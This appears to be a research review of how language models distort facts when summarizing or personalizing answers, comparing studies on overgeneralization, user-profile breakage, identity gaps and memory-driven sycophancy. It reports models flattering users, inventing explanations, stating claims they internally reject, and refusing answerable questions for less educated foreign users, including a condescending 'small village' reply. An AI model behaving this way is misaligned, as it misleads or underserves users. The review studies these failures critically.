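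According to one abstract, a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. In LLaMA 3.3's version, the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. This version omitted the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

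People overgeneralize as well, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had already written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries weren't significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 20% of the experts' summaries had one, for example, about 55% of the models' would, which is less than three times the experts' percentage.

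These rates probably overstate how often a summary would mislead someone. In one example of an overgeneralization, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" but still specified that the finding was about adults with obesity. Few readers would draw a wrong conclusion from that. The prompts also didn't specify a reader, so the study tests summarizing and provides only indirect evidence about tailoring.

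However, a summary can match a paper's abstract and still overstate the study. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different places. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section.

### The same sentence, read by different people

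Whether a broad claim misleads also depends on the reader. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate from 1 to 5 how widely 18 research conclusions applied. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "the study suggests".

Psychologists rated the same generic statement 0.32 points less widely applicable than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated it 0.48 points less. Two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated it 0.25 and 0.53 points more widely applicable than laypeople did. These differences are modest, but they create a problem for tailoring. A researcher who reads "the drug reduces headaches" can supply some of the missing limits herself. A layperson is less likely to, and a model will probably cut those limits from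 the version it writes for her.

The researchers also asked people and ChatGPT-5 to choose the best way to report that a treatment had worked in a study. Among the people, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the unhedged "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged version 52% of the time. In one response, the reason given was that hedging can make the message harder for non-experts to interpret, so consideration for the reader became a reason to distort the content.

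### Summaries by newer models

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models newer than the ones in the 2025 study, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raters who didn't know which was which ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On 5-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries for coherence. This is awkward for readers who see only the summary, because they can judge its coherence but not its faithfulness.

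The most recent study, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), used a different task. Zyskind asked six frontier systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable, whether anyone had already studied particular research questions. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted papers that the systems couldn't have seen. For these, the systems claimed 43 times that an earlier paper had answered the question or come close, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When Zyskind had the systems check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

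So these models could usually recognize an overstatement, but they still made it when writing an ordinary answer. Greater capability alone may not fix this. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open, but their plain statements to the user differed more from those judgments.

Neither study used Peters and Chin-Yee's coding, so they don't reveal whether current models overgeneralize less often than those of 2025.

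### Insertions, deletions and substitutions

A rewrite can go wrong in ways other than overgeneralizing. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) sorts errors into three types. The sentence "While your shoes push down on the floor, the floor pushes up on them just as hard" can be used to illustrate them.

| Type of error | A rewrite that contains it |
|---|---|
| Insertion: new information | "While your shoes push down on the floor, the floor pushes up on them just as hard, because wood is springy." |
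| Deletion: missing information | "While your shoes push down on the floor, the floor pushes up on them." |
| Substitution: changed meaning | "Your shoes push down on the floor, and then the floor pushes up on them just as hard." |

A single rewrite can contain all three, so annotators give a separate label for each type.

The separate labels matter because a model can do very well on one and badly on another. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares experts' and models' answers to questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 75 answers each and never invented or misstated anything, but 67 of GPT-5's answers and 68 of Gemini's left out something the experts had included.

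The experts' answers were also incomplete. GPT-5 added information from the paper that was missing from the experts' answers 62 times, and Gemini did so 51 times. Some of what the experts and models left out was presumably unimportant, but counting omissions doesn't distinguish minor details from core claims.

Even trained annotators disagree about which deletions do harm. In one example from *Dancing Between Success and Failure* (2023), a simplified version of a sentence about a book's film adaptation left out a description of Samuel Fuller. Some annotators called this a bad deletion and others found it appropriate, since the description helps only some readers. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) therefore defines important facts relative to an audience and a purpose. Its scheme also has a category for facts that the reader needs but that are missing from both the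 source and the rewrite, which comparing the two texts would never reveal.

Insertions can be useful too. Liu and colleagues included a set of science articles to be summarized in accessible language. The human summaries scored below the models' average when everything absent from the source counted as an error, but their scores recovered when the claims were checked against outside knowledge instead. The researchers attribute this to people adding background on purpose, whereas models more often made things up.

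### One trial, three audiences

None of these comparisons tests whether some readers get less accurate versions than others. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) instructed three models to summarize the results of 200 clinical trials for patients, healthcare providers and payers such as insurers, using only the trial record. One annotator scored 51 of the 1,800 summaries by hand, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful).

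The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55. They averaged 2.29 on factual accuracy, which was mainly about whether the numbers were right. No audience consistently got more faithful summaries than another, though the patient versions did slightly worse on unsupported claims.

The audience may still make a difference. If the 51 summaries were spread evenly, there were only 17 per audience. Williams also scored all 1,800 with a program that estimates whether the trial record supports each sentence, but its scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). The large sample therefore provides little information about unsupported claims, the most common failure.

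### The same concept for the public and for experts

Explaining a concept gives a model more freedom than summarizing a document. In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten models each explain 2,194 concepts about mental, physical and social well-being, once for the general public and once for experts. Two other models then graded the 43,880 explanations from 1 to 5.

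The expert versions got lower scores for accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 4.72 for the public and 3.41 for experts, and o4-mini averaged 4.73 and 3.72. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to make factual errors when they write for experts. That is plausible, since technical explanations contain more claims that can be wrong. But the graders measured accuracy against definitions from Wikipedia and a dictionary, and someone writing for specialists has good reason to depart from those definitions. The graders also agreed less with human annotators about the expert versions.

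The grading criteria are a bigger problem for our question. Accuracy counted for both audiences, but only the expert versions got credit for identifying limitations and controversies. The public versions got credit for simple language, brevity, examples and practical advice. A concept could therefore be described as disputed in the expert version and settled in the public version without the model losing points for the difference. Jiang and colleagues scored each version separately, so their results don't show whether the two audiences got the same account.

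### Fitting the reader and losing the content

In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) assessed both the content of explanations and how well they fit their audience. They started with a program that predicts whether someone has diabetes or is at risk of a stroke. For each prediction, a standard method estimated how much each factor, such as age or body mass index, had pushed the result up or down. Their system then turned the same estimates into separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists. One language model planned and wrote each text, and another reviewed it.

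Three outside models correctly matched every text to its audience. Musicco and colleagues take this as a sign that the texts differed in content and framing as well as in headings and tone, which is a concern for anyone who wants the content to stay the same.

They also checked whether each text preserved the direction in which each factor pushed the prediction. The clinician texts scored 1.000 and the patient texts 0.698. The next table compares these patient texts with ones from a prompt that only named the audience. The last two columns show how often a text resembled real writing for patients more than writing for the other two groups.

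| How the patient text was written | Direction of factors preserved | Resembled patient writing: stroke | Resembled patient writing: diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, Gemma model | 0.991 | 4% | 27% |
| Simple prompt, Qwen model | 0.992 | 1% | 21% |
| Full system | 0.698 | 79% | 99% |

The texts best adapted to patients kept the least of the evidence, yet the outside models still ranked them first for that audience. Some of the loss may be vagueness rather than error, because a language model scored the direction of each factor's effect by reading the text. But at least one draft reversed the direction, listing hypertension and gender as reasons for a positive prediction when both had counted against it. The system's reviewer caught this error.

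Two of the changes were deliberate. The patient texts left out all numerical values and moved factors that patients can change, such as body mass index, up the list by an average of 0.6 places. Reordering can be harmless, but a patient who takes the first factor to be the most important may conclude that her weight raised her risk more than her age did. Telling her that the list starts with what she can change would prevent this.

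Readers' approval isn't a good check either. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, showed 216 people explanations of why a system had recommended a film. The highest-rated kind, at 3.63 out of 5, came from a model that had no information about the user's tastes or how the system had made its choice, so it had to invent the reasons. The lowest-rated kind, at 3.12, used the real reason. It was also much shorter, and people tended to prefer longer explanations, so the invented reasons may not have been what appealed to them, but they didn't rate those explanations lower for being false. They were judging recommendations for somebody else, and might have noticed false claims about their own taste.

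### When a falsehood is good enough

In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that scientists' idealizations, though false, can be part of genuine understanding if they are true enough for the purpose. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. No real gas is like that, but at ordinary pressures the difference hardly matters, and ignoring it makes it easier to see how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Elgin has also argued that a child who thinks humans descended from apes understands something about evolution, although strictly speaking humans and today's apes descended from a common ancestor.

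Schools also teach whole theories that scientists have replaced, such as Newtonian mechanics. Matthew Slater defends this differently in *How to Justify Teaching False Science* (2008). He argues that science lessons should mainly help students understand how science works and what kinds of facts it seeks, and that they can gain this understanding from a false theory. His argument is about schooling and doesn't carry over easily to assistants, because someone who asks whether a drug will help her headaches wants to know about the drug.

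The main objection to both defences is that the reader can't tell which parts are false. A physicist knows that gas molecules attract each other, and she uses a different equation when a gas is about to condense, but a beginner has no reason to trust one part of the explanation less than another. At school, a later teacher may correct the simplification, but someone who asks an assistant a single question may never see it corrected.

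This is a strong objection to unmarked falsehoods, but it can't rule out all simplification. A complete account of a gas would be useless to a beginner, and marking every approximation would make the explanation hard to follow. It matters more whether the reader will run into the false part when she uses what she has learned.

### The reader's next question

That suggests that a simplification should lead the reader to the same answers as the full account on the questions she is likely to ask or act on next. It can leave less likely questions unanswered, but it should avoid suggesting wrong answers to them.

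A child who reads "Humans descended from apes" can correctly answer "Are we related to chimpanzees?" but not "Then why are there still apes?", which is an obvious follow-up. "Humans and apes have the same distant ancestors" is just as easy to read and lets the child answer both questions.

Keeping a qualification often adds only a few words and doesn't make the text harder to read. For example, "The drug works" is inadequate for a mother deciding whether to give it to her child. "In a small six-week trial, it reduced headaches in adults" contains no difficult words, and she can see from it that the trial didn't cover children.

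The basketball fan learning Newton's third law needs to know that the two forces are equal, because she may well ask whether a heavy player pushes harder than a light one. The explanation can leave out the fact that forces between distant charges take time to travel, since this won't affect anything she is likely to ask about shoes and floors.

The condition also allows versions to differ. An insurer will probably ask whether the drug is better than a cheaper one, and a patient whether it will make her drowsy, so their summaries can include different details. But if both ask how well the drug works, their summaries should give them the same answer. If the insurer learns that the benefit was small and the patient learns only that there was a benefit, the summaries have failed, even if every sentence is true.

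A model that misjudges its reader will predict the wrong questions, so it is safer to collect questions from real readers than to infer them from a user profile. Comparing the rewrite with the source claim by claim is still useful, because it can find a missing claim that nobody thought to ask about.

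## Tests that keep the question fixed and change the user

Suppose the basketball fan and the art student both type "When a player jumps, does the floor push on her as hard as she pushes on the floor?" The assistant tells the fan yes, but tells the art student that the floor pushes slightly harder. Because the question was worded identically, the difference must come from the user profile or from chance.

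In a user-swap test, researchers put the same question to the same model several times, changing only the user profile, and usually include a run with no profile. Comparing real users' conversations would be less informative because users also word their questions differently. A ten-year-old asking about forces may get a worse answer than a physics student because her question was vaguer.

The test only works for questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the user, so a question about paracetamol doses would be a poor choice. Most experimenters use multiple-choice questions from exams, which a program can mark.

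Chance is harder to rule out, which matters for almost every number below. Models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce two different answers. Even a model set to always pick the likeliest word may switch between two nearly tied options when someone adds an irrelevant sentence to the prompt. A careful experimenter would therefore run the no-profile version more than once and add a version with irrelevant text of the same length as the profile.

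### Breakage rate and personalization bias

The breakage rate is the share of questions answered correctly without a user profile that are answered wrongly with one:

breakage rate = (right without the profile, wrong with it) ÷ (right without the profile)

If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without a user profile, and 4 of those 80 wrong with one, the breakage rate is 4 ÷ 80, or 5%. The formula leaves out the other 20 questions, so if the profile turned 6 of them from wrong to right, accuracy would rise from 80% to 82% and the breakage rate would still be 5%. A model that guesses on some questions will also have a breakage rate above zero when the user hasn't changed, because some of its lucky guesses won't repeat.

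Personalization bias compares users with each other. It is the average distance of each group's score from the mean score over all groups:

personalization bias = (|s₁ − m| + |s₂ − m| + … + |sₙ − m|) ÷ n

Here s₁ is the model's score when the profile describes group 1, n is the number of groups, and m is the mean of the n scores. If a model scores 80% for teenagers, 78% for the middle-aged and 76% for pensioners, the mean is 78% and the bias is (2 + 0 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 1.3 percentage points. If the model scored 60% for all three groups, the bias would be zero, even if it scored 80% for a user with no profile. Because distances from the mean can't be negative, random variation in the scores raises the bias instead of cancelling out.

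### Stated preferences

Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, introduced the breakage rate and a test called PERG, which has about 7,200 multiple-choice questions on common misconceptions, everyday knowledge and academic subjects. They paired each question with a preference that should affect how an answer reads but not which option is correct, such as "I prefer straightforward and concise responses". The prompt told the model to tailor its answer to the preference.

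GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a breakage rate of 5.0%. The small open model Mistral-7B had the highest, at 26.3%. Okite and colleagues also report the overlap between the correct answers with and without a preference, from which we can calculate how many answers changed from wrong to right when a preference was added. The table gives both numbers per 100 questions that the model answered correctly without a preference.

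| Model | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6 | 4.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.5 | 5.0 | −6.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 | 12.7 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 10.6 | 27.0 | +16.4 |

For the two strongest models, gains offset most of the losses, which looks more like reshuffling than damage. The smaller models got worse. Qwen3-32B improved a great deal, perhaps because it often failed to give a usable answer when given no preference, but it would look twice as fragile as GPT-4.1 if judged by breakage rate alone.

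Okite and colleagues also gave some models five preferences unrelated to the questions, such as ones about vegan skincare and team-building retreats. Llama 3.3 70B then had a breakage rate of 5.5%, practically the same as with a relevant preference. If the model were distorting facts to suit the user, the irrelevant preferences should have led to less breakage than a request about how to explain things. It seems more likely that any extra text about the user changes some close decisions. However, Mistral-7B had a somewhat lower breakage rate with the irrelevant preferences (20.6%), so the content of the preference may matter more for weaker models.

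On the questions about misconceptions, answers went wrong least often when the user preferred clarity or brevity, and more often when she preferred background, practical examples or step-by-step reasoning. Okite and colleagues suspect that these last three preferences lead models to overthink short, simple questions. On the academic questions they found no consistent pattern, though a preference for brevity could remove reasoning that a hard question needed.

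Two of their examples show that some broken answers are much more serious than others. Asked whether evil spirits can possess people, a model given no user preference chose "No, spiritual possession isn't real." Given a preference for background, it discussed religious traditions at length and then chose the option that people can be possessed, so a reader would come away with a different answer. In the other example, a model given a preference for practical examples was asked how many times a cat can die. It chose "A cat has nine lives" over "A cat can only die once", then explained that this is a popular saying, not a scientific fact. The program marks that choice as an error, but nobody who read the explanation would believe that cats die nine times.

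Most of the models also became more likely to answer without clearly picking an option, so some of the breakage may be a formatting failure. But multiple-choice questions may also hide errors. When Okite and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write out full solutions to mathematics problems, it made more errors than on the multiple-choice questions.

### Past conversations

A chat history contains much more information about a user than a one-line preference does. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a test called PFQABench from the long chat histories of 500 users. Half of its 1,000 questions are personal, so the model needs the history to answer them. The other half are factual, and the history should make no difference to the answers. The factual questions require combining several facts, such as working out who directed a film and then where that person was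 born.

Sun and colleagues attribute an error to personalization when the model answers correctly without the user's chat history and wrongly with it, which is also what the breakage rate measures. They found that these wrong answers often matched something in the user's past chats.

Sun and colleagues also propose an explanation for what happens inside the model. A language model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers, and adding a user's history shifts those numbers. We can picture one direction in the space of these numbers as separating true answers from false ones. If the shift were at right angles to that direction, the history could change the tone without changing the facts. They argue that it usually isn't, so adding the history also moves the model along the direction between true and false.

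Their evidence is that the model's final-layer representations differed more between the two conditions when the history had led to a false answer than when the answer had stayed true. Their account predicts this result, but the result is only weak evidence for it, because these are representations of the answer itself, and two different answers would have different representations whatever had caused the change.

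Sun and colleagues then tested whether a personalized teacher passes on its errors. The teachers were four models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the learners were two smaller models with 1 and 3 billion. For each pair, they used 100 factual questions that the learner couldn't answer alone. The learner controlled the length of each discussion with the teacher and then answered the question. When the teacher had the user's history, the learners' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average (p = 0.016 over the eight pairs).

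No person took part in this experiment, so the 10.5% does not estimate how much less people learn. Stray remarks about somebody's holiday plans easily disrupt a model with a billion parameters, while a person would recognise the plans as her own and skip them. She might also notice if an answer about a film director closely resembled something she had said last week, or she might find it more convincing for that reason, in which case the simulation would understate the problem. The experiment does show that the errors can survive several rounds of conversation, at least when the learner has no other source to check.

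### Education, English and country

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) is the best-known test of how a user's identity affects a model's answers. It is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers placed a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 on school science and 817 on common misconceptions, and varied the user's education, command of English and country.

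On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. They were least accurate for users who were both. On the science questions, GPT-4's accuracy mostly did not fall, and Claude Opus had the largest gaps by country. The table gives Claude Opus's percentage of correct science answers, which was 95.6% with no biography.

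| User in the biography | More educated | Less educated |
|---|---|---|
| American man | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| American woman | 95.0 | 91.6 |
| Chinese man | 95.7 | 84.8 |
| Chinese woman | 95.3 | 82.8 |
| Iranian man | 92.9 | 79.8 |
| Iranian woman | 91.3 | 80.1 |

The two columns differ in more than education. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted the first set of biographies from real PhD students' web pages and had a model draft the second, so they also compared closely matched pairs. When the user was less educated, Claude's score fell from 94.1% to 91.7% for the American and from 94.8% to 69.3% for the Iranian.

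Some of these lost points came from refusals. Claude declined to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It told one of these users that the topic "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered the same questions for other users, so it was able to answer them. This is a crude form of fragmentation, since only some readers get the fact.

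Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures. "Jimmy" from Texas "didn't get much schoolin'", and "Alexei" from a Russian village fishes and tinkers with old cars. Claude sometimes replied in the same voice, explaining in a rural drawl that its own schooling hadn't covered biology. It had apparently taken the biography as a character to play, and a character who never studied biology should get biology questions wrong. Part of the gap may therefore reflect that misunderstanding rather than worse service to less educated people.

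Not every biography had the expected effect. In the matched comparison, Llama 3 8B's score on science questions fell from 88.7% to 67.4% when the biography described the highly educated American. On questions about misconceptions, it scored higher with the less educated Iranian's biography than with none. For a model that small, including any biography in the prompt may affect scores more than whose biography it is.

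### Identity that users don't state

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations instead of invented biographies. They placed each of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots before a fixed set of questions, and recorded how likely Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were to answer yes or no. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits and politically charged facts, and a further set asked for a starting salary. A doctor checked that the advice on each symptom shouldn't depend on who had it.

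In some of these areas, the models' responses differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. After conversations with older users, both models leaned towards answers that American conservatives favour, and after conversations with women, towards answers that liberals favour. They also recommended lower salaries to most non-white users than to white users with the same qualifications.

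The title suggests larger changes than the results support. Each question was tested in thousands of conversations, so even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and about 5% of comparisons would be significant by chance. Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of a yes, which can shift without changing the answer a user would see. Averaged over all the questions in an area, the differences by gender and ethnicity were roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, and a difference of 0.1 would move a probability of 50% to about 52.5%. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. For the medical and legal areas, they chose the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect.

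Their test measures whether users get consistent answers, not whether the answers are right. The study shows that an earlier conversation can affect a later factual answer in ways that correlate with who the user is, but it doesn't show that dialect or word choice is responsible, because the conversations also differed in subject and some users may have mentioned their age or religion outright.

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to infer a person's gender, race, income, location and education from neutral questions, such as what to know before a cruise. GPT-4.1 and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. This doesn't show that models make such guesses unprompted when they answer a question about cruises. But if they do, even a run with no profile may reflect the model's assumptions about the user.

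### Stable knowledge, varying answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a plainer profile in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, which also makes it clearer that the identity is the user's. The profile was "You are a helpful assistant. I am" followed by one of 18 identities, such as a teenager, a Hindu or an unemployed person. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on questions about misconceptions varied by up to 3.8% between identities.

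Zhang and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is true. The best probes were right 86–87% of the time for every user identity. The information needed to answer was therefore present whoever was asking, and they conclude that identity affects which answer the model produces but leaves its knowledge intact.

This is in tension with the account in which a user's history distorts the model's representation of facts. The two can be partly reconciled, since a chat history is a much stronger intervention than "I am a teenager". Also, a probe shows that information is available somewhere in the model, while a final-layer representation is closer to what the model is about to write. The correct answer could stay readable in the middle layers even if later layers distort it. Settling the matter would require both measurements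 on the same model with the same histories.

The four tests also covered general knowledge, ambiguous questions and unsafe requests. Across three models, personalization bias was below 1 percentage point in ten of twelve cases. The large exception was gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, at 4.5 points on general knowledge. The typical effect is therefore small, and some of it could be chance. Suppose a test has 800 questions and the model is effectively tossing a coin on 80 of them. Even if the user's identity made no difference, the best score across 18 identities would typically beat the worst by about 2 percentage points, and the personalization bias would be about 0.4 points.

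Trivial details can affect accuracy as much as the identities do. When Zhang and colleagues added phrases from real users' prompts, "I was born in 1985" changed Llama's accuracy on misconceptions by 2.1 points, and "As a father" changed it by 0.9. The effect of the birth year looks more like sensitivity to wording than stereotyping, since it is hard to think of a stereotype that would lead Llama to give people born in 1985 different facts.

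### Two results that point the other way

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, asked nine models 499 questions on philosophy and 500 on law. In one condition, the user added that she strongly believed a particular wrong answer. Another condition kept that statement and added a persona of 100 to 150 words with her age, education, income and personality.

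| Subject | Change in accuracy: wrong opinion only | Change in accuracy: wrong opinion and persona |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Law | −0.15 | −0.16 |

The opinion caused nearly all of the agreement with wrong answers. On philosophy, eight of the nine models agreed with the wrong answer about equally often with and without the persona. On law, seven of the nine did, and one model, Mistral Small 3.2, agreed significantly less often with the persona (57.2% against 67.8%). This is reassuring for people worried about profiles, because knowing a lot about a user didn't make a model noticeably more willing to accept her factual mistakes.

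This result is only partly reassuring, because no condition gave a persona without an opinion, so the experiment doesn't test what a profile does by itself. A strongly stated wrong answer may also hide subtler influences. The experiment could also have missed real differences. With about 500 questions and agreement around 30%, a gap would have to be five or six percentage points to be significant in the test Kelley and Riedl used, and most of the effects in the other studies are smaller than that.

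*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) reports a test in which models predicted how groups of Americans had answered opinion surveys. Young Democrats and old Republicans hold different opinions, so a good model should have changed its predictions when the identity in the prompt changed. Replacing the whole identity moved the answers of Mistral-7B by less than 2% of their total error, and those of a version trained to follow instructions by 3.9%. In one case, the real gap between two age groups was 11 percentage points, but swapping the identity moved the prediction by only 1.7.

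The measure also records only how much closer a prediction comes to the new group's real answers when the prompt names that group, so a prediction that changed but remained equally wrong would count as no movement. Robbani shows that a model can make poor use of an identity it has been given, which is some evidence against identities always having a powerful effect. We can infer little from it about whether an assistant gives an Iranian and an American the same facts.

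### Why the results seem to clash

Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are put on the same scale. For GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, stating a preference reduced right answers by about one per hundred questions. In most of the tests with 18 identities, groups differed from the mean by no more than a point on average. In the March 2026 experiment, the persona lowered accuracy by about one further point. These figures measure somewhat different things, but none suggests that an ordinary profile makes a capable model much less accurate on exam questions.

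The alarming numbers come from very small models, biographies written in dialect, long chat histories, and a breakage rate that counts the answers that got worse but not the ones that improved. Of these, I think the chat-history results are the least likely to be an artefact and the most worrying for real products, because assistants with memory do put old conversations in front of new questions.

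Ordinary variation between runs could explain much of what is left. If a change in the prompt randomly altered a few close decisions, we would expect roughly this pattern of five losses and four gains in a hundred. That would still matter to users, since the fan and the art student could get different verdicts on several questions in a hundred. But the remedy would be to make the model less sensitive to wording in general, rather than fairer to art students.

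The profiles are mostly artificial. Kelley and Riedl drew each trait at random, so a persona could be a retired 20-year-old, and two of the five irrelevant preferences in PERG contradict each other (one user both dislikes and prefers self-paced learning). Real profiles are more coherent and are often relevant to the question, as when a physics student asks about physics. This could make them more helpful, or give the model more plausible ways to go wrong.

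Larger and newer models are often less affected by changes in the user, but not always. Within PERG, the larger Llama, Gemma and Mistral models were more robust than the smaller ones, and GPT-4.1-mini broke less than half as many answers as the older GPT-4o-mini. Yet Qwen3-32B broke more than Qwen3-8B when neither used its reasoning mode, and Claude Opus, one of the strongest models of early 2024, had some of the widest gaps between users. Mistral-7B had the highest breakage rate in PERG but barely responded to a change of identity in the survey task, so the task apparently matters as well as the model. The general assistants in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026.

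Multiple choice is the most serious limitation for anyone interested in explanations, because leaving out a claim or qualification doesn't affect the score. If the fan and the art student are both given the answer "the forces are equal", a program awards both full marks, even if only one of the explanations includes the fact that the forces act on different bodies.

Kelley and Riedl found a similar change when models wrote freely. Each model defended a position in a debate, and the user then strongly disagreed. A second model compared pairs of replies and judged the one written with a persona to be more open and less confident 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For one of the models, they also ran a control that most of this research lacks, replacing the persona with a description of Washington, D.C. of similar length. The effect disappeared, whereas a sentence or two of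 demographic facts was enough to produce it, so extra text alone can't explain the change. The judge was itself a model, and the debates had no correct side, so a more hesitant reply wasn't necessarily worse. It would be worse in an explanation of Newton's third law, because hedging about whether the forces are equal weakens a core claim.

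## Studies of assistants that remember their users

Besides exam questions, people ask assistants about personal matters, such as whether they were wrong to skip a friend's party. An assistant that remembers its users can predict fairly well which answer they would like, so most studies of memory measure how often assistants agree with their users. These measurements are hard to interpret because agreeing is often correct.

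### Agreement and framing

Suppose the basketball fan writes, "The floor pushes on me exactly as hard as I push on it, right?" The assistant should agree. If she instead writes that a truck pushes harder on a car than the car pushes back, agreeing would be sycophancy. A researcher who counted only agreement would score both replies the same.

She might also ask, "How much harder does the truck push?" If the assistant replies that it depends on the truck's speed, it accepts her assumption that the truck pushes harder, even though it hasn't endorsed any claim she made. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) separate these two problems in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They define agreement sycophancy as being too affirming or flattering, and perspective sycophancy as mirroring the user's viewpoint too much. For instance, an assistant might describe a news story from a liberal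 angle to a liberal without ever telling her she is right. They acknowledge that people will disagree about how much mirroring is too much.

A reply can comfort someone without accepting her framing. Kelley and Riedl also had their judge model compare replies to 250 requests for personal advice. It rated the reply written with a persona as more emotionally validating 66% of the time, but more accepting of the user's framing only 27% of the time. When the models had information about the user, their replies were more sympathetic but also challenged the user's account of the problem more. Users may not notice the challenge, though, because a sympathetic and hedged reply can sound like agreement.

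### Two weeks with 38 students

Jain and colleagues used real conversation histories instead of invented personas. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini. Each student sent between 14 and 277 queries, with an average of 90. The researchers then put new questions to five models, with and without information from these conversations.

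Ten of the questions described everyday conflicts and ended with a version of "Was I wrong?" They came from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the asker was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the asker was wrong. GPT-4o scored the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 82% of the time.

Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a model extracted from those conversations.

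| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The changes are percentage points, so with a memory profile Gemini failed to suggest any fault in roughly three replies out of four.

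The summary had more effect than the conversations it came from, perhaps because the prompt that supplied it also told the model to personalize its answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Some of their other results support this. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to agreement where they measured it. Unrelated factual conversations, with no information about the student, raised agreement by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

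Kelley and Riedl's results also fit this explanation. They used questions from the same Reddit forum, but gave the models random personas with no instructions about how to use them. The personas made the replies more comforting without changing how the models assigned blame.

The size of the increases is less certain than their direction. The Reddit readers had judged full posts, while the models saw shorter, more general versions that may have made the user's fault less clear. Llama produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories, so the researchers had to exclude those cases. They also couldn't test the memory features of commercial products, which may extract and use information differently.

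To test for perspective sycophancy, Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Each student compared two explanations, one written with access to her conversations and one without, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reflected her political views.

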